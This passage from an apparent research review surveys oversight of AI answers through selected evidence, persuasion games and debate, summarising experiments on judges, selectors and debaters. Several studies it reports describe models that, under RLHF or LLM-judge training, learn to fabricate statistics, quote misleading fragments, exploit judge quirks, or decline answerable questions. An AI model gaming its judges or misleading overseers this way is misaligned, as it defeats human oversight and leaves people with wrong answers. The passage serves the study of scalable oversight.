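In one example, five facts are each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to say yes only if at least three support the speaker, but the speaker can show at most two. If the listener says yes whenever shown two supporting facts, the speaker wrongly succeeds when exactly two exist, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations.

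The best rule divides the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and the listener accepts only if the speaker shows two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with three supporting facts always has at least two in one group, so the listener never rejects a justified request. A speaker with exactly two supporting facts has both in the same group in four of the ten possible cases, so errors fall from 10 in 32 to 4 in 32. The acceptance rate H stays at 100%, while F drops from 62.5% to 25%.

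No rule can do better. Whatever a speaker with exactly three supporting facts shows, a speaker with only two of those three could also show. So for each of the ten combinations of three facts, the listener must either reject a justified request or accept an unjustified one from a speaker who has only two of the three. Each pair of facts belongs to only three combinations, so three errors can cover at most nine of the ten, and any rule must make at least four.

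The grouping works because it leaves unjustified speakers with fewer acceptable pairs, and it has nothing to do with which facts matter most. A judge of snippets could try a similar rule, such as requiring two snippets from the same chapter. But to choose a good rule, the judge would need to know how often right and wrong answers can meet it, which is usually unknown for a real text.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that when the number of possible situations is finite, the listener gains nothing by responding at random. The best rule is also credible, meaning that the speaker can behave in a way that makes the listener still want to follow the rule after hearing the evidence.

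Credibility can fail when the listener has a third option, which matters for judges who may abstain. The paper gives an abstract example that fits this case. Suppose answer A is right 40% of the time and answer B 60%. The selector most wants the judge to accept A, and prefers acceptance of B to abstention. If A is right, the selector can show only snippet *a*; if B is right, it can show either *a* or *b*. The judge's best rule is to accept B after *b* and abstain after *a*, so that the selector shows *b* whenever it can. But then *a* appears only when A is right, so a judge who sees it will be tempted to accept A. If the selector expects the judge to accept A after seeing *a*, it will always show *a*.

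#### When the judge can check something

The earlier *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) is about a listener who can check one fact. An employer wants to hire a candidate whose average performance in two previous jobs was above the midpoint of the scale, but has time to interview only one former boss. If performance in each job is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, checking the first job and hiring anyone above the midpoint gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. The employer does better by letting the candidate choose the job and requiring a score in the top third of the scale. This reduces errors to one in six, the lowest possible. As with the 20 sentences, an interested party's choice can be more informative than a fixed check if the judge raises the standard.

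Choosing at random which claim to check helps when the speaker must make claims before knowing which one the listener will check. Suppose a request is justified if at least two of three facts are true, and the listener can check only one. The speaker names two facts, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which to check. If only one fact is true, the speaker can name it along with a false one and go undetected half the time. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the error rate is 3 in 16, compared with 4 in 16 for the best rule without a coin. A judge with time to open only one of two cited passages could also choose it by coin toss.

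For problems with two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule has an error rate of at most a third. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting everything gives an error rate of δ. If the listener instead asks for both facts and checks one at random, anyone making an unjustified request must misstate at least one fact, so the listener catches at least half of these requests and the error rate is at most (1 − δ) / 2. Whatever δ is, one of these two rates is no more than a third.

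### A debate over a few features of the world

In these models the judge protects itself by reasoning about how the selector chose. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge that doesn't reason this way but hears from two opposed debaters. In their model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question can be calculated from them. The debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns truthfully revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

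If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal all of them and the judge learns the truth. But with one more relevant feature, the result can be completely wrong in the worst case. Although the judge hears 2N features, the dishonest debater can use every turn to reveal irrelevant ones.

Kovařík and Carey describe several kinds of question that cause trouble. Some are unfair to one side. Suppose an applicant qualifies only by meeting ten conditions and has met them all, but the honest debater can show only six. If each condition is met half the time, the judge will put the chance that the applicant qualifies at 1 in 16. Other questions stay unsettled until the end. For example, if the answer depends on whether the number of true features is odd or even, a single missing feature could reverse it. A debater can also waste the opponent's turns by raising apparent problems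 that each take a turn to explain away.

The model works better when features are independent pieces of evidence. Their effects then add up on a logarithmic scale, and each debater shows the strongest evidence for its side. The judge's remaining error depends on the evidence not shown, which cancels out if it is equally strong on both sides. If the debaters show their strongest evidence first, the judge can also put an upper bound on what is left, since no remaining piece can be stronger than the last one that side showed.

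In the 20-sentence source, the leftovers can mislead. Suppose exactly four sentences favour the answer, and each debater may show four. One shows all the favourable sentences, which together multiply the odds by 81. The other shows four of the 16 unfavourable ones, but each multiplies the odds by only 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The judge is then 97% confident in the answer, although the whole source would justify only 59%, because the evidence against the answer is spread across 16 weak sentences and the judge doesn't see 12 of them.

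Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap their speaking order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. That test would miss this error, because the order makes no difference when the evidence is independent.

Their debaters can only reveal individual features. Kovařík and Carey think real debates may depend on the ability to make broader claims that an opponent can challenge. In the last example, the second debater could say that only four of the 20 sentences favour the answer. The first debater could refute this by producing a fifth. If it couldn't, the judge would have good reason to settle on 59%.

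## How often one-sided evidence gets wrong answers accepted

One-sided selection misleads a judge only if the source contains something that seems to favour the wrong answer and the judge finds it convincing. Experiments can measure how often both happen with real texts and readers. Perez and colleagues ran a very simple one in 2019, in which each selector defended one answer with one sentence.

### One sentence chosen to persuade

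The experiment used 100 questions from the RACE exams and 100 from DREAM, a similar collection of exam questions about dialogues. RACE questions have four options and DREAM questions have three, with only one right answer each. Each option had its own selector, which had to support it whether or not it was right, so most selectors were supporting wrong answers.

The selectors were programs, and most were designed to convince a judge model, a version of BERT trained to answer these exam questions. One kind gave the judge model each sentence alone in place of the passage, recorded the probability that the judge model assigned to the selector's option, and chose the sentence that produced the highest probability. Another kind was a separate BERT model trained to predict these probabilities without running the judge model. Neither kind needed to be told which answer was right.

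People then took over as judges, picking an answer after seeing the question, all the options and the one chosen sentence. RACE passages averaged about 18 sentences and DREAM passages about 12, so people saw only a small part of each. Five people answered for every combination of question, option and selector, and those who were more accurate than average earned a bonus. For comparison, people also answered without seeing any sentence from the passage, and three annotators chose by hand the sentence that best supported each option.

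The table shows how often people chose the option that the selector was defending.

| Source of the sentence | RACE, option right | RACE, option wrong | DREAM, option right | DREAM, option wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Human annotators | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Software that matched words to the option | 74.2% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 24.5% |
| Search with a large BERT judge model | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
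| BERT model trained to predict the judge model | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

On RACE, a sentence from the trained selector roughly doubled the false acceptance rate, from 15.8% to 31.1%. It also raised the correct acceptance rate from 52.5% to 74.6%.

In one example from RACE, the passage contains some support for the wrong options too. The question is what causes many big fires, and the right answer is people's carelessness. But the passage also mentions that a lighted cigarette or a broken bottle on dry grass can start a fire, and that a fire sometimes starts on its own. The selectors found a sentence for each of the four options, and people who saw only one of these sentences chose the option it was meant to support.

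On RACE, the sentences human annotators chose were about as convincing as the trained selector's. On DREAM, the annotators' sentences were more convincing for right answers and slightly less convincing for wrong ones. So programs from 2019 could already match people at finding support for a wrong answer. Current LLMs might find more persuasive sentences. The 2019 selectors also had to quote whole sentences, so they couldn't drop an inconvenient condition by cutting a sentence short.

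### What the extra acceptances are worth

Whether the chosen sentence made people better judges depends on the measure. Perez and colleagues do not report the figures below, which are calculated from the published acceptance rates for the trained selector. The calculations assume that every option comes up equally often, so one answer in four is right on RACE and one in three on DREAM.

| | H − F | H / F | Share of accepted answers that are right | d′ | c |
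|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, no sentence | 36.7 points | 3.3 | 53% | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| RACE, chosen sentence | 43.5 points | 2.4 | 44% | 1.15 | −0.08 |
| DREAM, no sentence | 14.9 points | 1.5 | 43% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| DREAM, chosen sentence | 41.0 points | 2.1 | 52% | 1.10 | −0.20 |

On RACE, H − F improves by about 7 points, but an accepted answer is less likely to be right. This seems to be because the sentence mostly made people readier to accept whatever option it favoured. In the signal-detection figures, discrimination (d′) barely changes, while the criterion (c) moves a long way towards acceptance.

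On DREAM, the same kind of sentence made people much better at telling right options from wrong ones. The main difference is that, with no text, people scored 52.5% on RACE, twice the chance rate, but 43.3% on DREAM, only 10 points above chance. Some RACE questions can be answered from the wording of the options. One asks which statement about deserts is not true, and the right choice is "There aren't any living things in the deserts." The judge model picked it whatever sentence it was shown, probably because such sweeping statements are usually false. A chosen sentence adds less when the options already contain clues like this, and it may distract people from them.

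The fall from 53% to 44% in the share of accepted answers that are right also depends on how many answers are right overall. If nine in ten were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, that share would fall only from 97% to 96%, and judges would accept 75% of the right answers instead of 53%. One chosen sentence can therefore be useful for checking an accurate system even if it is harmful for checking a poor one.

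The values of d′ and c are approximate because the formulas describe a judge who accepts or rejects a single answer, whereas these people had to pick one of several options. Without a sentence, the acceptance rates for the four options of a RACE question must add up to 100%. Someone who guesses at random accepts each option 25% of the time, and the formula gives that person a c of 0.67, as if they were strict. With chosen sentences, each option's rate comes from a separate test, and the four rates add up to 168%. Part of the apparent change in strictness therefore comes from the format. The formulas also assume that evidence affects only the option under test, but a sentence may point people towards a rival option.

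With only 100 questions, the improvement in H − F on RACE could be due to chance, but the increase in false acceptance is much too large to be due to chance.

The word-matching software chose the sentence whose words were closest in meaning to those of the option. On RACE, its sentences worked almost as well as the trained selector's for right answers (74.2% against 74.6%), but less well for wrong ones (24.7% against 31.1%). The pattern on DREAM was similar. More skilful persuasion therefore helped wrong answers more than right ones, perhaps because the best sentence for a right answer usually shares words with it and is easy to find.

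On DREAM, the sentences chosen by the word-matching software even made people less likely to choose a wrong option than if they had seen no sentence. People may have taken a weak sentence as a sign that the passage held nothing better, which is how a judge should reason about chosen evidence. The sentence may also have supported a different option.

### Sentences that convince only one judge

A program that selects sentences to convince a particular model may exploit a quirk of that model instead of finding real evidence. Perez and colleagues tested this by showing the selected sentences to other judge models, from simple word-matching programs to a larger BERT. Every selector was most convincing to the model it had targeted, and the same sentences tended to convince similar models. Sentences from the trained selectors worked best on other models, which chose the option those sentences supported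 more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence.

Exhaustive search was more likely than the trained selector to find quirks in the judge model. On a question about a former name of Yueyang Tower, where the right answer is South Tower, the search found sentences that made the judge model choose Xianmei Tower or Sanzui Tower, although neither sentence supported those names. The trained selector probably chose fewer such sentences, because it had to predict the judge model's reactions and odd reactions are hard to predict. On RACE, across right and wrong options, people picked the option the evidence was meant to support 42.0% of the time when the trained selector chose the evidence, compared with 38.4% for search aimed at the same judge model.

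Tricks that work only on one model are therefore less dangerous to a human judge. But the sentences that most strongly convinced the model also tended to convince people, so a selector that practises on a model can still get better at persuading people.

### Training a model on human verdicts

Perez and colleagues' selectors could only choose among existing sentences. Training an answering model on judges' verdicts also rewards whatever persuades them, but the model can write anything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training used for GopherCite.

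Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier debate study. They gave it questions from QuALITY, each with the right option and the most tempting wrong one, and had it choose one and argue for it. They then trained it further with one of two reward models. The specialised one was trained on people's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

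To measure the effect, the researchers hired 35 judges with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The judges had three minutes to consider the story, the question, both options and the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and did not know whether the argument came from the model before or after training. They rated their confidence that the model was right in steps of 25%, and any rating above 50% counted as accepting the model's answer.

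| Reward model | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. To compare false acceptance fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specialised reward model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so giving up early doesn't explain the errors. More than 70% of the judges made more errors on the trained models, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

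#### How the arguments changed

The model invented evidence even before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Sometimes it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave judges an easy reason to reject the answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with precise economic figures and text marked as quotations. Wen and colleagues say the model fabricated statistical evidence. A judge accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

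In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the story that seemed to support a wrong answer. Judges found these answers hard to reject even when they looked up the quotations. Software that checks quotations would have caught invented ones but not these. Wen and colleagues describe the arguments qualitatively, so their account doesn't show how much each problem contributed to the increase in false acceptance.

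They found a similar effect in programming, where judges could write their own tests. Training the model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests raised the judges' false acceptance rate from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote. Those few tests were also a small sample of evidence, though the judges chose them themselves.

### A reward model that never saw the story

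Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models received only the question, the options and the argument. Without the story, which the judges could read, the reward models could not check whether a quotation was genuine or an answer was right.

The answering model also had too little information. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, or a few hundred words, although stories in the dataset average about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86% to 89% of the cut stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. By the end of their rerun of the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It could rarely work out the right answer, so the easiest way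 to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result must have depended on the model or prompts as well as the missing text.

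Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately given the reward model limited information, because people with little time can't check long texts either. They also argued that many developers outside the largest companies still have to cut texts short. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper describes its training as standard and mentions neither restriction.

This criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training. A developer who gives the reward model the full source would probably see smaller effects, and perhaps more accurate answers. But the study is still relevant to judges who never see the source, because it suggests what may happen if a developer trains a model on such a judge's verdicts without even checking the quotations.

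Chandna and colleagues did not show the new model's answers to people, so the new experiment also leaves open how persuasive the remaining errors are. A model that is right 72% of the time might still give wrong answers that are more convincing than before.

### How far model judges give way

Developers often use an LLM instead of a reward model trained on human verdicts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school maths problems with another LLM as the only source of reward. This judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to assess whether the solution was right. Because it received the whole problem rather than snippets, the results show what can happen when none of the problem is hidden.

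Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training, then kept that cut-off fixed. The table shows results for the smaller of two answering models, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | False acceptance before training | False acceptance in steps 101–150 | Answering model's accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
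| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

The false acceptance rate before training poorly predicted the rate afterwards. Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B all began at 27% or 28%, but ended between 76% and 89%. Even the best judge accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, although it was more than ten times the size of the model it judged.

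The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one solution, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gives the total as 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step is correct, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

Poor training methods could also explain why accuracy failed to rise. To check, Wang repeated the training using the correct answers to set the reward. The larger answering model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then improved by about 5 points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judge. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with perfect feedback, which makes its flat accuracy weaker evidence against the judges. Its large declines under the weakest judges are harder to attribute to poor training.

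#### The judge's ability or its lead over the model?

A modest judge can be fooled even by a weaker model, so the gap between them isn't all that matters. Some researchers expect a judge to be easier to exploit the further it falls behind the model being trained, and Wang tested this by comparing pairs with different gaps. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger model. But the 3-billion-parameter judge reached Wang's main threshold for being fooled about 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge, and ended up accepting more wrong answers.

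Across 12 combinations of judge and model, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). How deeply judges were fooled correlated more weakly with the gap (−0.30), and that correlation could easily be due to chance. But the two measures overlap, and Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate them.

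The study also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, where the judge is much weaker than the model. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it could solve the problems about as well as the model could. Wang cites another 2026 experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge was weaker than the model, and weakening it further made the model exploit it faster.

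As with the chosen sentences, some tricks worked on only one judge. Wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B were hardly better than before at fooling Llama-3.2-3B, while those that had fooled Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B were somewhat better. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, ran Wang's experiments and wrote the paper under his direction. Wang says he checked all the results, but independent replication would be valuable.

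### When the higher score is real

An optimiser can exploit a judge without retraining the answering model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that revised a system to earn better verdicts. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the process found that the judge responded to certain words. Earlier revisions had given no sign of this weakness, and the score alone could not distinguish the increase from a real improvement. The developers also refined the instructions for a judge of code quality over six rounds, but report that this did not fix it.

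Other projects have had better results. In *How2Everything* (2026), researchers trained three models to write how-to instructions, using their own judge model for the reward, and then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the output. Scores rose by 10 to 13 points with the original judge and by 7 to 11 points with the other two. Most of the improvement remained when the judge changed, but it was smaller in five of the six comparisons, as it would be if the models had also learned what the original judge in particular scored highly.

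*QUBRIC* (2026) found that models trained using a judge with 32 billion parameters did about as well as those trained using a judge with 235 billion or a leading commercial model. Each judge applied a rubric, a list of specific criteria, instead of forming an overall opinion. A rubric can help a weaker judge by telling it what to look for, but someone still has to write criteria that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the final scores in this comparison.

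A second judge is a better check than the original, but it may share its weaknesses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compared four model judges on correct answers to factual questions. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when that judge accepted the answer.

Training on these wrongful rejections can teach the answering model to decline questions it could answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, models that could decline to answer learned to do so more often on the kinds of question where the judge tended to reject right answers, even when they knew the answer. They declined these questions 7 to 11 percentage points more often than models trained with random rejections. Across all questions, both groups declined about the same number that they could have answered, so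 a developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss the increase on some kinds of question.

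## Evidence chosen by two opposed sides

A selector defending a wrong answer benefits from leaving out evidence against it. A second selector who wants a different answer accepted has a reason to show the judge that evidence.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) includes an example from a story about humans on a ship run by a machine. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same passage, which fits either answer. In it, the machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. A writer replying to the bounty-hunter argument then quoted another line, "My masters merely wish to question and examine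 you," which gives a judge good reason to doubt that the masters are bounty hunters.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of using such opponents to supervise AI systems. They based it on the claim that in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments can show where this is true.

### What the opponent needs

An opponent can correct a misleading snippet only if the source contains counterevidence short enough to quote. The museum's website has such evidence, because the sentence about free Sundays begins with the date they end. The ship's story contains no bounty hunters, but there is no line to quote that shows this, so the writer had to quote what the masters want instead.

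The opponent also has to find the evidence and fit it into the evidence budget. One decisive sentence fits easily, but a case built from many weak signs may not, as the formal models of debate showed. Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to win by refuting a single point, which keeps debates short. They acknowledge that this works less well when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

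A judge can learn more from a small amount of evidence when an opponent can challenge each claim, as in the 20-sentence example. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. If one player falsely says a spot is green, the other can disprove this by revealing that spot. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game informally, but they left formal tests to later work.

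A judge that sees the contrary evidence must still weigh it correctly. Some of Xu's model judges listed evidence on both sides but gave a firm verdict for one of them.

### A digit seen through a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested evidence selection by two opposed sides on images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. The judge had to name the digit from only a few pixels of each image. The researchers had trained it on randomly chosen bright pixels.

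In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, but both could test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move. The program defending the false digit could therefore exploit any weakness it found in the judge.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Chosen by both sides, liar can change its digit | Chosen by both sides, liar must name its digit first |
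|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar could change its digit, it won whenever the judge named a wrong digit. To be right, the judge had to rate the true digit above all nine others using the same few pixels, half of which the liar had chosen. Even so, the judge was right more often than when it saw randomly chosen pixels.

Making the liar name a digit in advance helped the judge much more. The honest player could then choose pixels that distinguished the true digit from the liar's. The liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked, so this version was not easier merely because the judge had only two digits to compare. Questions with fixed answer options give an honest selector a similar advantage, because it knows which answer it has to discredit.

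Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the liar could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. The honest player could have refuted this by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only bright pixels. Snippets have a similar limitation with negative claims.

### One sentence for each answer

In another test with the RACE and DREAM questions, Perez and colleagues showed people the sentences chosen for all the answer options together. Because selectors sometimes picked the same sentence, people read on average 3.3 of the 18.2 sentences in a RACE passage and 2.4 of the 12.2 in a DREAM passage.

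| What people saw | Accuracy on RACE | Accuracy on DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences matched to the question alone | 69.2–69.7% | 77.5–79.1% |
| Sentences picked by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences from competing selectors (eight kinds) | 65.7–73.2% | 70.0–83.8% |
| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Competition removed most of the harm that one-sided selection can do. When people saw only the trained selector's sentence for the right answer, they chose that answer 74.6% of the time on RACE and 77.3% on DREAM. When they saw its sentences for every option, they chose the right answer 71.6% and 77.8% of the time. The sentences for wrong answers therefore had little effect on accuracy when people could compare them with the sentence for the right one. Competition also doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which answer deserves support.

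Having two opposed sides choose the evidence showed no clear advantage over other ways of choosing sentences. On RACE, the best competing selectors were simple word-matching programs, and their sentences were no more useful than those picked by people. On DREAM, the best competing selector did slightly better than people, but it was the best of eight and was tested on only 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Another of the eight scored well below software that matched sentences to the question alone.

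Each selector chose only one sentence, without seeing the others' choices. The experiment therefore tests whether judges benefit from seeing evidence for every answer, but not whether they benefit from selectors replying to each other.

### Adding arguments to the snippets

In the experiment that included the Si Pond question, Parrish and colleagues tested snippets with and without written arguments. All judges had 90 seconds with the story. In about half the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had judged it the best distractor. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets for both answers, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

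Judges also tended to choose the option with more snippets. An option's share of the choices rose by 2.8 percentage points with each additional snippet, or by 4.2 points when the snippets came with arguments. The analysis combines right and wrong options, so it doesn't show whether extra snippets helped wrong answers as much as right ones. Writers may also have found more snippets for options the story supported better. But if judges respond to the number of snippets as well as their content, both selectors have a reason to fill their budgets with weak snippets.

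Neither writer saw the other's argument, so they could not respond to each other. The two-turn study added replies by freelancers, who also chose snippets to go with them. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes for each decision.

| What judges saw with the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
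| Snippets, including those from the replies | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The replies made almost no difference, and the small decline in accuracy with arguments could be due to chance. The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong verdicts fell to 13–14% with or without arguments, while right ones fell to 61–67%.

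### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The judges in both of these studies could consult the story. Later experiments hid it.

Khan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, argue for opposite answers to questions about science-fiction stories. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote at the same time after reading all earlier turns, and software marked exact quotations as verified. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts of up to 150 words, and a preference model picked the most persuasive.

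For comparison, a single copy of the model argued for one answer while a person or another model questioned it, a format called consultancy. The advocate defended the wrong answer half the time. It could use 300 words per turn, so transcripts in both formats had the same 900-word limit. Otherwise, debate might have done better just because judges had more to read.

The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 candidates for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

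*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, similar experiment with people as the debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. A single advocate could use twice as much, and the judge decided when to stop. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater and as a single advocate.

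| Experiment | Two opposed debaters | One advocate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, people judge | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo argues, a model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Michael and colleagues: people argue, people judge | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 argues, people judge | 78% | 80% | – |

In Khan and colleagues' study, debate helped both human and model judges, but it still left a considerable gap to the 92.5% scored by a model judge that could read the whole story. Combining several people's verdicts on each question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

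The evidence from Michael and colleagues is weaker. The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant. The researchers also collected the debates and consultancies partly at different times and with different participants, although they report checks that partly control for this. Six members of the research team took part. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the researchers detected no difference between debate and consultancy.

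In debates between humans, judges saw on average only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% when there was one advocate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can rely on a claim without much supporting evidence if the opponent fails to refute it. A single advocate's claims can't gain credibility this way, so the advocate has to quote more.

### Why judges still accepted wrong answers

Both groups of researchers reviewed the cases that human judges got wrong. The table shows the most common problems, and a single wrong verdict could have several.

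| Problem | Khan and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Debates** | | |
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
| Judge missed clear evidence or an argument | 25% | 38% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 26% | 21% |
| **One advocate** | | |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest advocate | 74% | 52% |

With one advocate, judges usually went wrong because they never saw the decisive passage. An opponent can solve this only by finding the passage. In many of Khan and colleagues' failed debates, the honest debater didn't quote a line in the story that proved the right answer or refuted a false claim. Sometimes it repeated old quotations instead of offering new ones.

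A better debater could avoid these mistakes, but other errors would be harder to prevent. In 26% of the failed debates, Khan and colleagues thought the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

Judges also contributed to the failures in Michael and colleagues' study. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond to whatever had changed the judge's mind. The study's percentages are rough because judges got only about 25 debates wrong.

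### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive advocates

Khan and colleagues also tested whether making models more persuasive helps or harms a judge who can't see the source.

In one study, researchers created 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. The debaters argued against one another, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the winners. The researchers used the judge's choices to rate the debaters, much as chess players are rated, without using the right answers. Every model was more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters.

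With a single advocate, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive draft from a larger set helped wrong answers more than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, so extra drafts mainly improve their arguments for wrong ones.

Michael and colleagues' results follow the same pattern if people count as more skilled debaters than GPT-4. Judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debates (84% versus 78%), but less accurate when there was only one advocate (74% versus 80%). When a single advocate defended a wrong answer, people misled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 13%. GPT-4 also selected evidence poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

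Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect in 2024. More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate when the judges couldn't see the article, but the pattern was less clear on other tasks. Picking the most persuasive of four drafts did not significantly improve accuracy.

These experiments used existing models without training them to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates on questions about long texts. This training made model judges more accurate, but training single advocates to persuade did not.

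### Quotations without arguments

Parrish and colleagues report in their titles that debate does not help, while Khan and colleagues report a large benefit. They disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have snippets from both sides. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, judges who saw a debate got both arguments and quotations from the story, while judges who didn't see one got no text from the story.

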